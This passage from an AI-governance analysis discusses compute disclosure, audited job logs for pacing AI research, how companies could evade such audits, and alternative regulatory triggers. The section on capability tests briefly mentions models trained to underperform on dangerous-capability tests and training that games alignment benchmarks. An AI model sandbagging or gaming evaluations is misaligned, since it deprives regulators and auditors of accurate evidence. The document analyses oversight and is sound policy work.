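The EU already makes companies report compute totals confidentially, which gives the regulator what it needs but doesn't help forecasters. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, considers public release desirable but less necessary than verification by an auditor.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues for publishing evidence that AI could escape human control, and most of the argument also applies to compute. Outside scientists have different incentives from company staff, and they can judge an evaluator's work only if they see what the evaluator saw. If the European Commission accepted an implausible compute total today, nobody outside would have the information to object.

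A regulator could compromise by publishing each figure after a delay. A one-year delay would hardly affect estimates of long-run trends, and by then the figure would be less useful to rivals. But outsiders would be slow to detect recent changes. For example, OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling faster in February 2026, and under a one-year delay outsiders would have to wait until 2027 for compute figures for the models involved. With a six-month delay, they would already have the first figures.

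Another compromise is to publish only the band that a model's training compute falls in. If the bands had edges at 1e25, 3.2e25, 1e26 FLOP and so on, someone who assumed the middle of the band (on a logarithmic scale) would be off by at most a factor of 1.8. The public would also know whether each model was above the EU and American thresholds. Two models in the same band could differ by up to a factor of three, so rivals would learn less than from a rounded total, but forecasters could not measure efficiency by comparing two models released a few months apart.

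If the public sees only a band or an old figure, a dishonest developer has to deceive only the regulator. The EU's rules exclude exploratory research from the compute total, so a company could lower its total by labelling an early part of the training as an experiment. It would have most reason to do this if its true total were just above the boundary between two bands. The regulator could catch this by inspecting the job records, but outsiders could not detect it from the published information.

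### Shares of a company's compute

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* listed three things the company was measuring: the share of its AI research that AI systems do, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it allocates compute. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, the company estimated that safety work used about 6 percent of its research and development compute in the week of July 13 to 20, and that research driven by AI systems used about 12 percent.

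*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it included compute among the metrics because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research. The United Nations' *Verification of frontier AI* (2025) likewise lists the amount and allocation of compute among the things inspectors could check now or soon.

The share of research compute spent on safety doesn't reveal the amount unless the research total is also known. By You's estimate, Anthropic's compute bill for July to September was almost $10 billion. If half of that was for research and development, the 6 percent for safety would be about $300 million for the quarter. If only a fifth was, it would be about $120 million.

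The share of compute spending that goes to research can also fall while the amount spent on research rises. Anthropic's compute costs rose 77 percent from the second quarter to the third, according to Strauss and O'Reilly. If research had dropped from 60 to 40 percent of those costs, Anthropic would still have spent 18 percent more on it. The computing power Anthropic bought grew less than its costs, because some of the new capacity was short-term and priced well above its long-term contracts.

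Forecasters would still benefit if companies published the share of their computing power that goes to research. Chip counts show roughly how much computing power a company has, and Epoch AI estimates this for five leading developers, but chip counts do not show how that power is divided. A regulator enforcing a threshold would learn little from the shares, because they do not reveal how much compute went into any one model.

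A dishonest developer could pick an unrepresentative week or label ordinary product work as safety. Training a model to follow instructions more reliably, for example, could plausibly count as either. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators from several organizations and give them access comparable to that of its own risk-assessment teams, which should make such misreporting harder.

### Audited logs of computing jobs

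The AI Futures Project, the group behind Plan A, wants auditors to verify such shares. Lifland made the general case in November 2026, and Dean and Larsen published a design a week later in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026).

Each company would log every job that runs on its chips. Each entry would record the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time, and the person or account responsible. For a research job, the entry would also include the code and datasets, the agent that started the job, and any further jobs it launched. For a job that runs a finished model, the entry would include the model, the number of tokens, and whether the output is used in training.

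The company would then convert the chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-hours. Staff and AI classifiers would sort the jobs into those that could improve capabilities and those that could not. Perhaps every two weeks, the company would publish each group's share of compute, its method, an estimated error rate and any discrepancies that the auditor could not resolve. It would also describe about 30 randomly chosen projects that had been sorted into the second group, with larger projects more likely to be picked.

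Dean and Larsen designed this plan so that a slowdown could be verified. In their example, a company that uses 66 percent of its compute to improve capabilities cuts that to 20 percent and shifts most of the difference to serving customers. In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, they roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (AI systems rapidly improving themselves) by a year. They are not very confident in any single detail of the plan.

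A cap set as a share of a company's compute allows more in absolute terms as the company grows. Going from 66 to 15 percent cuts the compute for capabilities by a factor of 4.4. You finds that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year. If its computing power grew at that rate, its compute for capabilities would return to the original amount in about 13 months. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, studied 36 innovations used to train Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and concluded that caps on compute alone were unlikely to slow such innovation much.

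#### How a company could cheat

Dean and Larsen consider seven attacks, five of which target the stage where the company records its jobs. They worry particularly about two others, doing the work on compute outside the company and classifying capability research as something else, because these can happen without anyone deliberately lying.

Epoch AI estimates that the best-resourced frontier developers together probably still use less than half of the world's AI computing power. A developer could rent some of the rest under another name, or benefit from experiments that a partner ran. Dean and Larsen propose that each company state explicitly that it is doing neither, so that its report would be false if it did.

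There is no clean boundary between capability work and other work. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, point out that counting everything an AI company does as capability work would be simple and hard to game. They allow exceptions so that companies can spend compute on safety and on serving customers, but they would count doubtful cases as capability work. If auditors found the exceptions too hard to judge, Westover and Sheffield would consider dropping the ones for narrow safety work and product development.

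A company could also run jobs that never enter the log. The chips offer little protection against this. Even the H100 has no sealed record of its use, according to *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026), and whoever controls the server can reset, forge or suppress its counters. An auditor would have to compare the logs with other evidence, such as chip deliveries and electricity use.

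Dean and Larsen think the basic method would fail against a company with a strong motive to cheat, but that more robust auditing could limit the error to about 6 percent even then. That figure is a projection for a design only weeks old. If it means 6 percent of a company's total compute, it would also leave room for a lot of hidden work. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, that would have been about 104,000 H100-equivalents, which could perform 3.3e26 FLOP in three months at 40 percent utilization in 16-bit, more than three times California's threshold. An audit of that accuracy could confirm that a company had cut capability research from two-thirds of its compute to a fifth, but it could not rule out a secret frontier model.

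*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* similarly concludes that all totals and shares are too coarse to expose covert development. It calls for evidence on each job, recorded so that nobody can later claim that a different job ran.

Regulators could also use job-level records to determine whether a model exceeds a compute threshold. An auditor could trace a model's training jobs through the code, data and links in the log, add up the chip-hours, and calculate the FLOP from the chips' speed and utilization. Dean and Larsen's public report does not include such totals, but a law could require the auditor to confirm which models were above the threshold.

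#### Checking for any training at all

Governments could avoid counting training compute by banning all training on monitored chips. Inspectors would check that the chips were running only permitted models, for instance by repeating a random sample of the calculations. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, says that checking whether training stays under a FLOP limit is arguably harder but would let some training continue. Lui warns against relying mainly on the inference-only check. That check would not help forecasters measure past progress, and a cheating government would still look for unmonitored chips.

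Plan A is the most open proposal. *Total research transparency would be nice* (Cotra, 2026) describes it as letting everyone see almost anything that one AI researcher could see, including training code and scaling curves. Forecasters and regulators would have every figure discussed so far, and companies would lose nearly all their trade secrets. Only work on undeclared computers would stay hidden, and the people doing it could still read everyone else's methods.

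### Is training compute still a good first filter?

These proposals assume that compute is worth reporting. Heim and Koessler (2024) defended training compute as a first filter for deciding which models need a closer look, because it correlates with capability, developers can calculate it before training a model, and others can verify it. They argued that regulators should not use compute alone to decide which safeguards a model needs, and they expected that thresholds would need to be updated and supplemented with other measures.

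In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), Sara Hooker, a computer scientist then at the AI company Cohere, argued that fixed thresholds were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk, because the relationship between compute and risk was highly uncertain and changing fast. Hooker recommended adjusting thresholds as the field changes and using other measures of risk alongside compute.

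Later events have supported Hooker's view of fixed thresholds. Reasoning models improved greatly with a modest amount of extra training and with more compute when answering, which training totals do not include. In *The Inference Gap*, Caparelli Piochi makes this the main objection to rules centred on training. Anthropic also says that some of its 2026 models advanced the frontier with less than 1e26 FLOP. A threshold used as a first filter can catch some harmless models, because closer review will clear them, but it should not miss the most capable ones.

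Better algorithms alone could explain much of the drift. President Biden's order set its threshold at 1e26 operations in October 2023. The equivalent threshold for the same capability should now be about 1.1e25 if algorithmic efficiency has doubled every year since, or about 3e24 if it has tripled every year.

Heim and Koessler's case has held up better on timing and records. A company can still calculate a training run's compute before the run begins, when no capability test is possible, and the figure can still be checked against the company's invoices and logs. More compute also still improves models built with similar methods, so the argument for using compute as a filter holds if the law sets the threshold low enough and keeps adjusting it. A threshold of 1e25 FLOP would probably still catch most leading models, but it would also catch many ordinary ones.

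Hooker's remedy would require more disclosure. A regulator setting a threshold at, say, a tenth of the largest training run to date would need to know the size of that run, and the companies most likely to have carried it out do not publish the size of their training runs.

### Triggers that need no training figure

Policy analyst Dean Ball and Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed regulating developers instead of individual models in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). The rules would apply to a company based on its overall size as an AI developer. Their example of a trigger was spending $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

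Regulating companies instead of individual models removes many of the counting problems. A regulator would not have to decide whether three updates make one model or three, or how to treat a teacher model. The rules could also cover a company's security and its use of unreleased models, which a model-based law may miss. Anthropic's models below 1e26 would not affect whether the company was covered. OpenAI spent $5 billion on research compute in 2024, which would place it above the threshold without an estimate for any particular model.

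The main objection to a spending trigger is that dangerous models may not stay expensive. A training run of 1e26 operations costs only about $140 million, so a company that could copy published methods or distil another company's model might build a powerful model for far less than $1 billion. The trigger can also catch a large firm whose AI research is harmless, unless the law defines which research counts. A dishonest developer could avoid the trigger by booking research as product development, spreading it over affiliated companies, or taking free computing power from a partner. Financial auditors would check the total spending, but they are not used to judging which projects advance AI.

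Revenue is easier to audit. California and New York already use a $500 million limit, though only for companies that have also passed the compute threshold. Anthropic took in $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026, according to Strauss and O'Reilly, so any plausible limit would cover it. But revenue measures commercial success, which may come well after a company trains a dangerous model. A developer that is funded by investors and sells nothing would be exempt without having to hide anything.

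A law could instead apply to any model that passes a test of dangerous capability, such as finding flaws in software. This trigger tracks the risk most directly and would cover an efficient small model. But a regulator can test only a model that exists, so the trigger cannot apply before training, as a compute threshold can. A dishonest developer could also submit a weaker version, run the test without the tools the model normally uses, or train the model to do badly on it. Even honest results are hard to interpret. Cotra writes that outsiders struggle to tell whether a company's training merely taught its models to game alignment benchmarks. Krywko writes in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that independent auditors' methods are also developing more slowly than the systems they test.

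The think tank IFP proposes a trigger based on how far a company has automated its own AI research. Regulators would specify in advance which automated activities pose severe risks. A company that passed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources from those activities to other work, such as serving customers and building new applications. The trigger would require measurements like Anthropic's estimate that AI-driven research took 12 percent of its research compute. A developer could keep that number low by having a person formally approve each experiment that an AI system had designed and run, and an auditor would need the job records to detect this.
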